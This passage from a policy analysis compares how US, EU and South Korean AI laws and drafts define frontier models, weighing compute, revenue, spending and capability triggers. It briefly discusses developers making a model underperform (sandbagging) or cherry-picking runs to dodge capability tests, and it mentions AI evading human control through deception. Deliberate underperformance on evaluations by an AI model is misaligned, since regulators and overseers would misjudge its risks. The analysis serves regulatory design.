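| Compute and capability | 5.6 | 0.95 | 85% |

Adding either condition excludes 2.4 risky models. The capability test removes nearly all the false alarms, while the revenue condition removes only 30% of them and is no better than random selection at picking out harmless models.

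The argument for a revenue condition is that it exempts the companies least able to afford compliance. Writing a safety framework is a minor expense for a company with $5 billion in revenue but may be a serious one for a company with $5 million, so the condition removes the most damaging false alarms. Revenue may also be linked to risk if high sales mean that more people use the model. But it is a poor guide to the risk from a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. Because SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, such a company could have a leading model on the market for months before it qualified as a large developer.

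A revenue test also can't bring in models that the compute threshold misses. Four of the five highest scorers in the earlier comparison, including GPT-5, are below 10^26 operations. If GPT-4.5 passed that threshold, as Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI still counts as a frontier developer, and duties on the company would apply. But a duty that applies only to each frontier model would not cover GPT-5.

California's legislators knew about this gap. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller systems may pose risks in the future and left those risks to later legislation.

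### The federal drafts of 2026

Members of Congress have mostly followed the states. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, matches California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Its trigger therefore does not include capability.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of coverage, each of which adds duties to the one before:

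| Level | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessment |

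The bill counts a company's AI spending over 36 months, including spending by its affiliates. A company that had spent $700 million in that time, including $200 million on one model above 10^26 operations, would have to report on the model. It would not need a framework or an audit, however dangerous the model proved to be.

The trigger doesn't include capability, and the power to update it is limited. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. This would help as training budgets grow and ordinary models pass 10^26 operations. The summary mentions no power to lower a threshold or to add a model below it, so an efficient but dangerous model would not be covered unless Congress changed the law.

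A particular model's risk matters only once the model is covered. The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model is above the compute line. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which could prevent a state from using a capability condition to cover models below that line.

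The third federal text is a confidential draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published on 16 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Published accounts mention no capability condition in its trigger.

As in the FRONTIER Act, a model's dangers would matter when the government tried to block it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

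In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft as rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. Stronger rules would therefore require another act of Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

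### David Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, an investor who has served as a White House adviser on AI, criticized the Anthropic draft the day after Politico published it. He asked whether 10^25 operations still marks the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He added that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

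The first part of the objection is sound, since dozens of models had already passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025. At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, training a model at the lower threshold would cost around $10 million. A start-up with ordinary venture funding can afford that, and the price is falling.

The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend. The forecast cited earlier, of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, covers the whole world, and one company often makes several. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and don't train models near this size. Large numbers of them would come under the law only if adapting someone else's large model made them frontier developers, which depends on how the bill treats modifications.

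This objection is also to the level of the threshold, not to the use of compute as a signal. Congress could address it by raising the threshold or adding a test of company size. A higher threshold would leave out efficient models such as GPT-5 unless models could also qualify through test results, as under an "either" rule. None of the federal drafts takes that approach.

### A capability definition kept by a federal agency

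The Center for Data Innovation proposes replacing the compute threshold with a capability-based definition. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write the definition in consultation with industry, based on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address. A single federal definition would also keep state and federal laws from diverging.

Tying the definition to specific risks improves on SB 1047's performance criterion, which used general benchmarks. A small model would no longer qualify just because it matched the leading models of 2024 at mathematics, but it would qualify if it could help someone make a weapon.

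Leaving the definition to an agency has advantages too. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that agencies can write more detailed rules than legislatures, change them faster and draw on more expertise. But a court can strike down an agency's definition on grounds that would not apply to a statute. US courts have become less willing to defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and they expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of major importance. The paper describes a compromise in which Congress writes a broad definition and leaves the technical details to an agency.

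The revoked 2023 executive order had that structure. Its main definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The 10^26 figure was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. In the meantime, a developer of a general-purpose model had only the compute figure to check. A capability-based law could also leave developers with only a compute figure if its agency were slow to publish tests.

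Even with good tests, a definition based only on capability would come too late for duties that have to apply during training. The agency would also depend on developers for much of its technical knowledge, and developers would have an interest in tests that their own models don't trigger. Keeping a compute threshold alongside the new definition would address the first problem and reduce the second, because the largest models would be covered whatever the tests showed.

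### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers and stop classifying models altogether. A statute could identify these developers by how much they spend each year on research and development or on compute. Others in this debate usually want to regulate either models or uses.

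A company-based trigger avoids several problems with compute thresholds. A regulator wouldn't need to decide whether teacher-model training, the reasoning stage or synthetic data generation counts toward a model's total, since the same company pays for all of it. Meta's spending on Behemoth would count just as its spending on Maverick would. The law would cover GPT-5, whatever its training compute, along with everything else OpenAI makes.

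A spending threshold also allows duties to apply earlier. A company usually knows that it will pass a yearly threshold before it has settled the size of its next training run, so the duties can cover its security and internal use of models from the start. Spending is also harder to manipulate than a test score because it is recorded in audited accounts. Companies would still have some freedom to decide which expenses count as AI research, and the law would have to include affiliates, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do.

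The main argument against this approach is that a spending trigger, like a compute trigger, would miss risky models from small developers. A company that distils another firm's model, or builds a specialised tool like the toxic-molecule generator MegaSyn, may create a serious risk while spending very little. The trigger could miss more of these models as better training methods reduce what a company must spend to reach a given ability.

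A spending trigger can also be too broad because it may cover companies that never train a general-purpose model, such as a large retailer that spends heavily on recommendation systems or warehouse robots. Including that retailer does little harm if the duty is to protect valuable systems from theft, but it makes no sense if the duty is to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this second problem by covering only developers with a model above 10^26 operations, and by applying the heavier duties only if they also spend heavily on AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly proposes covering only well-resourced developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Both proposals exclude the retailer, but they lose part of the benefit of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because a company that spent $10 billion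 on AI and kept each model just below 10^26 operations would have no duties under either.

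## Rules that require both compute and capability

A few official texts from the United States, the European Union and South Korea pair compute with a second condition about the model itself, though none of them sets a test score. The American state laws instead pair compute with the developer's revenue.

| Text | Status | Scale condition | Second condition | What the second condition measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
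| US executive order (2023) | Revoked | At least tens of billions of parameters | High performance at tasks that threaten security | Dangerous ability, with no set test |
| Senate framework (April 2024) | Never became law | More than 10^26 operations | Broadly capable, or intended for a sensitive field | Generality or intended use |
| Senate bill (December 2024) | Defunct | More than 10^26 operations | Broadly capable, or designed for outputs in a sensitive field | Generality or type of output |
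| EU guidelines (2025) | In use | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, images or video | Type of output |
| South Korean rule (2026) | In force by most accounts | At least 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology, and a risk of widespread serious effects | Technical standing and a judgement of risk |

### The US definition of a dual-use foundation model

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by both size and capability. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through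 deception.

Of these texts, the order came closest to requiring both scale and dangerous capability. Adding safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, would not have removed it from the definition. But the order specified no test or passing score, so the developer of a large model had no agreed way to show that the model fell outside the definition.

In practice, the order's placeholder of 10^26 operations determined who had to report. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the placeholder was 10^23.

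The biological threshold was a small example of a "both" rule, since it paired compute with a type of training data. Developers choose their data before training, so they would have known early whether they met the threshold. Its lower compute number also made sense for a field in which Epoch AI found no model above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold still would not have covered MegaSyn, a toxic-molecule generator, because MegaSyn designs small drug molecules and does not learn mainly from biological sequences.

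### The Senate framework and bill

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of models that might help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), archived online by AGORA, took the 10^26 threshold from the executive order but left out the order's requirement that a model have dangerous capabilities. Above the threshold, it covered general-purpose models and models intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

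In December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the US Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). For specialised models, the bill replaced the intended-use test with a design test. A model qualified if its developer had designed it to produce outputs relating to one of the sensitive fields. Design is harder to dispute than intended use because the training data and the model's structure are evidence of it, while a developer can easily reword a stated purpose.

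The bill also covered only models accessible to users in the United States. This condition fits poorly with the main duty the bill imposed, a test and possible government review before release, because a new model normally has no outside users at that stage. A court would probably include models meant for American users, since otherwise almost no models would be reviewed. A powerful model that a company kept for its own use might still not be covered, unless employees counted as users.

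The bill's requirement that models be general-purpose would have exempted very few of them. Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, the three models above 10^26 FLOP in the earlier comparison, are all general-purpose, so the bill would cover the same three as a compute-only rule. In the example with 200 models, if 95% of the harmless models above the compute threshold are general-purpose, this requirement would remove about one of the 19 false alarms, while the hypothetical capability test removes 18.

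The condition would also have excluded few risky models, since a dangerous model of that size is likely to be general-purpose or built for a sensitive field. It would mainly have exempted very large models with a harmless specialty, such as weather forecasting. The clause on specialised models would have had even less effect, because no known biology model came near 10^26 operations.

A model's tested capability would have mattered only once the model was covered. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have designed an evaluation of how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and developers would have had to run the evaluation before release. Officials could then have reviewed the results for up to 90 days and banned the release if the risks remained too high. Knowingly releasing a banned model could have led to ten years in prison.

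Penalties like these could be costly for the developer of a harmless model that the bill wrongly covered. The bill's opening statement of aims says new requirements should not keep out new entrants, but it was the high compute threshold that protected them, since the second condition excluded so few models.

The Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose the listed risks. Congress could then have added a tested ability to the trigger, but only by passing another law.

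In *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, urged the senators to cover systems that people struggle to control, as well as misuse. The bill kept the narrower scope and barred officials from requiring its evaluations for any other risk. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

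### The EU's rule for general-purpose models

EU law has another compute threshold below the one in Article 51. The AI Act's basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy, apply to providers of general-purpose models. The Act says these models show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify how general a model must be.

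The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP would not count because it generates none of these outputs. The guidelines also exclude models that are competent only at narrow tasks, such as a speech transcriber trained with the same compute, even if they produce language. An unusually general model can count even if its training compute is below 10^23 FLOP.

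EU law thus has two tests. The first requires both compute and capability, and a model must pass it before Article 51's test, which requires either, can apply. A tool that designed dangerous proteins but produced no language would probably fail the first test, in which case the Commission could not designate it as a model with systemic risk.

The lower gate misses few capable general-purpose models because its compute threshold is low. All twelve models in the earlier comparison used at least 35 times that much compute. The guidelines' example with 3.8 billion parameters falls just short of the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and would have reached it if its developer had used 4.4 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion.

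Even this threshold will become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10^23 FLOP by early 2028. The guidelines' allowance for unusually general small models would then matter much more.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and report serious incidents. According to Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, these duties apply only if a model meets three conditions together:

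- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it represents state-of-the-art technology
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) lists the same three conditions from the science ministry's drafts, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also treats all three as required.

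Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), however, describes the trigger as 10^26 FLOP alone. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the decree signed on 21 January left out the safety provisions announced during drafting. If that is right, the extra conditions may come from guidance instead of binding law.

Later evidence favours the three-condition reading. In comments to the ministry dated 24 August, BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that Article 32 applies only when all three conditions hold and that the decree currently sets the compute threshold at 10^26. But BSA later treats any system above 10^26 as covered, so developers may find it hard to avoid the duties by relying on the other two conditions.

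Neither of those conditions is defined by a number. The draft guidelines that Bae, Kim & Lee summarise cover when to count compute, what to include and how to calculate it, but the summary includes no method for deciding what is state of the art. The method matters as models age. Grok 3 was within about five points of the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in February 2025, and is now far behind. Its developer's duties would lapse if regulators judged the state-of-the-art condition continuously, but would remain if they judged it at release.

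The condition on effects requires a judgement about risk, which the developer makes first. Eichen reports that developers must send the ministry their safety documents within three months of determining whether a model meets the criteria. A developer might argue that its safeguards leave no potential for widespread harm. The US executive order ruled out that argument by covering models even if they had safeguards, but the published accounts of the Korean rule leave open whether it does the same.

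In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the standard. By then, Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 were above 10^26 FLOP. The ministry may have relied on developers' published figures or thought that these models did not meet another condition.

In 2026, the ministry put out for comment a draft notice that would count all training-related compute, including fine-tuning, but let developers leave out compute that did not substantially improve performance. BSA objected that the draft doesn't define a substantial contribution, and that a company whose changes bring a model under the law would take on every duty, even for training it had no part in. For example, if one company trained a model with 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP and another added 4 × 10^24, the second would have to assess risks from the whole process after doing only 4% of the training.

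BSA wants the notice delayed. It expects a ministry study group, which began work in March 2026, to consider whether the compute threshold is still appropriate.

### The case for requiring both

In the 200-model example, a "both" rule with a real capability test covers between six and seven models, compared with 37 under the "either" rule. A regulator with 36 evaluators, the number the EU's AI Office had in August 2026, could assign about five people to each model instead of one.

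Such a rule also gives small developers certainty. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP knows without any testing that the Korean safety duties don't apply. Under Article 51, a provider below the compute threshold still has to consider whether its model matches the most advanced ones. A developer in South Korea loses this certainty above the compute threshold, where it has to interpret "state of the art" and "widespread" effects.

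The case for requiring both compute and capability is strongest when the duties are heavy, but South Korea's are fairly light. Its fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised a one-year grace period before imposing any. The narrow trigger is more consistent with the government's wish to promote the industry than with concern about ruinous penalties.

These advantages depend on what the second condition measures. A test that excludes most harmless models leaves the regulator with a short list, but a requirement that the model be general-purpose excludes very few models.

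### Models that escape

The main objection to requiring both compute and capability is that the rule can miss capable models trained with little compute. The Senate bill and the Korean rule would exclude nine of the twelve models compared earlier, including GPT-5, regardless of their capabilities. The EU's lower gate also requires both, but its compute threshold is a thousand times lower, so it excludes none of the twelve.

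Duties under a "both" rule have to wait for test results, as critics also object, only when the second condition is a tested ability. Most second conditions in the existing texts can be judged without test results. A developer knows before training whether it is building a language model or a chess program. The Senate bill could therefore have required security measures and safeguards during training, and its definition of a developer included anyone who had taken steps to start a training run.

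How easily a developer could escape also varies with the condition:

| Second condition | When the developer knows the answer | Likely way to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Type of output | Before training | Build a different kind of product |
| Intended use | Before training | State a different purpose |
| Judgement of risk | Open to argument at any stage | Claim that safeguards remove the risk |
| Tested ability | After training | Test weakly, or make the model underperform |

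A model's type of output is the hardest criterion to disguise, because customers can see it. It is also the least informative about danger, since a harmless chatbot and one that can help with a weapon both produce text. The Senate framework limited the problem with intended use by also covering general-purpose models, so a developer could not avoid the rules just by denying an interest in biology.

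### Why no law pairs compute with a test score

No law in force appears to require both a set amount of compute and a set score on a capability test. One reason is that a "both" rule covers no models until a regulator publishes the test, while an "either" rule can still cover them through compute. This risk is serious because tests can take a long time to develop. The US Senate bill gave officials a year to design their evaluation, and the European Commission still had no settled test for Article 51 more than two years after the AI Act became law.

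Compute is also easier to write into a definition than capability. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", along with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. The draft bill the company had circulated by October reportedly uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. A court can apply that number directly, while "strong enough" requires someone to choose the tests, set the pass marks and settle disputes about the results.

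A rule that requires both compute and capability is also circular if only covered developers have to test their models, because no one knows whether the rule covers a model until it has been tested. A legislature can solve this by requiring tests from every developer above the compute threshold, but compute alone then triggers the duty to test, and the test score determines only which further duties apply.

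## Compute triggers that proof of low capability can cancel

A law can use a compute threshold to trigger a developer's duties, then lift them if the developer shows that its model has low capability. The duties can start before training, and the regulator doesn't have to prove anything about the model first. The EU AI Act includes such an exemption, as did early versions of California's SB 1047.

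### How the exit differs from a "both" rule

Written as conditions, the two structures look alike:

"both" rule = compute above the line AND shown to be capable

cancellable trigger = compute above the line AND NOT shown to be incapable

If everyone knew exactly what each model could do, the two would cover the same models. They differ over models whose abilities are uncertain.

| Evidence about a model above the compute line | "Both" rule | Cancellable trigger |
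|---|---|---|
| Tests show that it has the capability | Covered | Covered |
| Tests show that it lacks the capability | Not covered | Released |
| Tests are unclear, or nobody has run any | Not covered | Covered |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the twelve models compared earlier, belongs in the last row. Its estimated compute is above 10^25 FLOP, and the 90% interval for its score runs from 141 to 158. With a capability line at 145, neither a regulator nor Alibaba could show with confidence which side of the line the model is on. A "both" rule would therefore leave it out, because the regulator must show that it is above the line, while a cancellable trigger would keep it in, because Alibaba must show that it is below.

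Alibaba could run more tests to settle the question, and a cancellable trigger gives it a reason to do so. Under a "both" rule, a developer benefits from not knowing what its model can do. Putting the burden of proof on the developer removes that benefit. The developer also has the best access to the model and its training records, but it still has an incentive to choose tests that the model will fail.

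### Article 52 step by step

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the two weeks often start before training begins.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run. A provider's notice to the Commission must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain the method. A provider that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking its total. If it planned for 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then decided to train on 20% more data, the new total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, and it would have two weeks from that decision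 to notify the Commission.

The Commission says in the guidelines that, for now, only compute can trigger this notice, either through the 10^25 threshold or through a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model is below the threshold may still have safety duties if the model matches the most advanced models, but the Commission doesn't expect a notice from that provider until a delegated act adds benchmarks or other criteria.

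The provider may attach arguments that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Before rejecting these arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, with no backdating.

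After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the separate criteria in Annex XIII.

Article 52 lets a provider request reassessment if the Commission designated its model, but not if the model met the compute threshold and the provider's arguments against classification failed. The provider must give new and detailed reasons, and can first apply six months after the designation, then again six months after a refusal.

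The procedure's timing is a weakness because providers submit their arguments with the notice, which often comes before training, when nobody can test the finished model. A failed training run is the clearest case of high compute producing a weak model, but the provider discovers the failure only after the notice is due. The Commission might agree to consider late evidence, though Article 52 does not require it to.

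### What the Commission accepts as evidence

Under the guidelines, a provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risk.

For the first argument, the provider should submit benchmark results or forecasts of them. It can make a forecast by training several small models with the planned method, plotting their scores against compute and extending the curve to the full-sized model. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, including its architecture, training data, expected tools and the length of text it can handle.

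The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which suggests that a close case will fail. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP starts with a better case than one whose model was trained with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 3.

The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so its provider has to show that it is well behind them. General benchmarks can show this fairly well, and the provider doesn't have to prove that the model lacks every dangerous ability. This makes the exit usable, but a large model with mediocre benchmark scores could leave the class even if it gave real help with building a weapon. The Commission would then have to discover that ability and designate the model.

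The second argument is harder to make because the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for releasing a provider from its obligations. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. That position is sensible, since a provider released because it had trained its model to refuse dangerous requests would no longer have a legal duty to maintain the refusals.

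There appears to be no public record of a provider using proof of low capability to cancel the compute trigger. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes a confidential platform for submitting notices, so an attempt could easily go unreported. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model's absence from it would not show whether the provider had won an exemption or never sent a notice.

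Providers may also see little to gain from seeking an exemption. They have to comply while they wait for a decision, and they have to tell a regulator that their new model is far behind its competitors. A company that already runs a safety programme for a stronger model saves little by getting a weaker one exempted.

The exit could become more useful for old models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Meta first notified the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B in 2027, the Commission's approach would be to compare it with that year's leading models, and Meta would have a strong case.

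### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

Early versions of SB 1047 let developers decide for themselves whether their models qualified for an exemption. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination". In April 2024, the amended text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed it a "limited duty exemption". Without the exemption, a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance with the bill's duties every year under penalty of perjury.

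According to the explainer *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a developer claiming the exemption had to certify why the model qualified, again under penalty of perjury. The developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities, the bill's term for abilities that could enable massive harm. The assessment had to include what the California Legislature called a "reasonable margin for safety" and allow for changes that people might make to the model after training.

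The required level of confidence fell as the bill advanced. MultiState reports that developers originally had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, and later had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none. The later standard is easier to meet because a developer can be reasonably sure of something without excluding every alternative.

A developer could also compare its model with others. Mowshowitz argued that a company spending $100 million on training in 2026 could have claimed an exemption, because someone else would already have trained a bigger model. That argument works only if the bigger model is known to lack hazardous capabilities.

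If a certificate proved wrong, a developer that had acted in good faith had 30 days to report the mistake and stop operating the model until it complied with the full duties. A developer that did so faced no further consequences. This remedy works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would do little for an open-weight model, which other people could go on using.

| Design choice | EU Article 52 | SB 1047's exemption |
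|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | Model is not among the most advanced, or poses no systemic risk | Model has no hazardous capability |
| Who decides first | The Commission | The developer |
| Duties before the decision | Apply | Apply |
| If the decision proves wrong | Developer notifies again, and the Commission may reverse its decision | Developer reports within 30 days and stops operating the model until it complies |

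In summer 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption, as part of a package meant to clarify and strengthen the bill. Self-certification was an obvious target for anyone who wanted a stronger bill, because the company with the most to gain from the exemption was the first to decide whether it applied.

Controversy over the sworn statements may also have played a part. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes critics who said developers would have to "prove" their models safe and could go to jail for any mistake. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted a similar claim. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest error would not have been a crime, but the threat was easy to exaggerate. Mowshowitz complained that people had repeatedly misrepresented the exemption.

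Removing the exemption made the bill's $100 million cost floor more important. The floor excluded cheaper models, but a developer that spent $150 million on a mediocre model above the compute threshold could no longer get it exempted by showing that its capability was low.

### Why low capability is hard to prove

One success shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failures leave room for doubt. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a dangerous task, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failures, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate a user who tried 500 times could expect five successes.

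This calculation accounts only for bad luck and assumes that the testers used the model as well as an attacker would. Different instructions, more thinking time or better tools could raise the success rate, and running the same weak test thousands of times wouldn't reveal this.

A correct result can also become outdated. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements made after the main training run raised performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have. With such improvements, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 6 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 required developers to consider such changes in advance, while the EU procedure relies on the provider to notify the Commission again.

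Considering abilities that future techniques might bring out is safer, but it makes low capability much harder to prove because the developer has to rule those abilities out. If the law required near certainty, hardly any developer could meet the standard, even with a harmless model.

### Strict and lax standards in the 200-model example

In the example with 200 models, the compute threshold flags 27, of which eight are risky and 19 are harmless. Two more risky models fall below the threshold. Proof of low capability can only remove models from the flagged group, so a cancellable trigger always misses at least those two.

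The effect of the exit depends on how the law treats unclear results. Suppose that the capability test has three possible outcomes instead of two, and that its errors are independent of those of the compute threshold:

| Test result | Share of risky models | Share of harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | 70% | 5% |
| Unclear | 25% | 35% |
| Clearly weak | 5% | 60% |

The first row matches the error rates used earlier, while the split between the other two rows is an assumption. If every developer above the compute threshold applies for release, three standards of proof give these results:

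| Standard for release | Risky models missed | Harmless models included |
|---|---|---|
| Near certainty, which nobody can meet | 2 | 19 |
| A clearly weak result | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Any result except "capable" | 4.4 | 0.95 |

If the standard of proof is so strict that no model can meet it, the rule covers the same models as compute alone. With the laxest standard, the rule makes the same errors as a "both" rule, including wrongly releasing 2.4 risky models from the duties, although the duties apply to those models until their release.

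The middle standard releases 60% of the harmless models above the threshold and only 5% of the risky ones. If one miss is as bad as seven wrongful inclusions, the middle standard's weighted error total is 7 × 2.4 + 7.6 = 24.4, compared with 33 for the strict standard and about 32 for the lax one. It has the lowest total of the three as long as a miss is between about 3.3 and 28.5 times as bad as a wrongful inclusion. The "either" rule from the original example does better than the middle standard once a miss is more than about 11 times as bad.

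Those figures depend on whether developers of harmless models apply. If only half of those who could meet the middle standard applied, the rule would include 13.3 harmless models instead of 7.6. A slow or expensive procedure can therefore make an exit nearly useless even when the standard of proof is reasonable.

Dishonest testing causes the opposite error. If the developers of all eight risky models above the threshold sandbagged their tests to get a clearly weak result, the rule would miss all ten risky models, just as a "both" rule would. Developers could also run a test several times and submit only the result that suits them. Under the lax standard, a risky model has a 30% chance of release after one test, but a 51% chance if its developer can pick the better of two independent runs. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring developers to disclose every run and by repeating some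 tests themselves.

### Removing precautions after testing

Heim and Koessler support using compute to trigger precautionary measures, as long as developers can drop the measures once tests show they are unnecessary. They applied this to the 2023 US executive order, which put pressure on developers of very large models to protect those models from theft. In their view, a company should be able to relax its security if it shows that its model stays below a certain level of capability or is otherwise safe enough.

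They interpret the EU's exit the same way, and argue that it makes particular sense when a model is in the class only because of its compute. A provider whose model leaves the class could stop the extra evaluations and risk assessments and drop the security measures it had taken as a precaution.

Starting with the precaution is reasonable even if most models turn out not to need it, because only one of the two possible mistakes can be corrected later. A developer that protects a harmless model for six months loses some money and can then stop, but if it leaves a dangerous model unprotected and someone steals it, no later decision can undo the theft.

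Article 52 fits this approach only partly, because the provider has to submit its arguments with the notice, often before the finished model can be tested. Letting the provider submit them after testing would fit Heim and Koessler's reasoning better, and the provider could then use test results instead of forecasts.

A company can restore security or resume testing if new evidence appears, but it can't undo the release of a model's weights. *Recital 112*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the EU Act's explanation of the procedure, says compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open-source release. A regulator could reasonably demand stronger proof of low capability from a developer that plans to publish its model than from one that will keep it on its own servers.

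## Compute as a first filter before capability tests

In a tiered scheme, every developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold must notify the regulator and test the model. The test results determine whether the developer must also add safeguards or limit the release.

### Matching duties to the quality of the signal

Heim and Koessler make the fullest argument for this design. Signals that are easy to measure, such as compute, tend to track risk less closely than signals that are harder to measure. They therefore recommend attaching light, provisional duties to crude signals, so that false alarms do less harm, and reserving burdensome, lasting duties for signals that track risk more closely. All else being equal, they would also set higher thresholds for stricter duties.

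Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should give regulators information about models that might cause large-scale harm and make developers invest in understanding those risks. Requiring developers to notify regulators and test their models does both. Test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs beyond any temporary precautions. The exception is when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. For example, they have supported using compute to decide which large cloud companies must check their customers' identities.

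Capability tests cost too much and come too late to serve as the first filter. The number of users can't serve either, because nobody knows it before release. Estimates of the risk itself would be the ideal basis for choosing safeguards, but Heim and Koessler consider the methods too immature to rely on alone.

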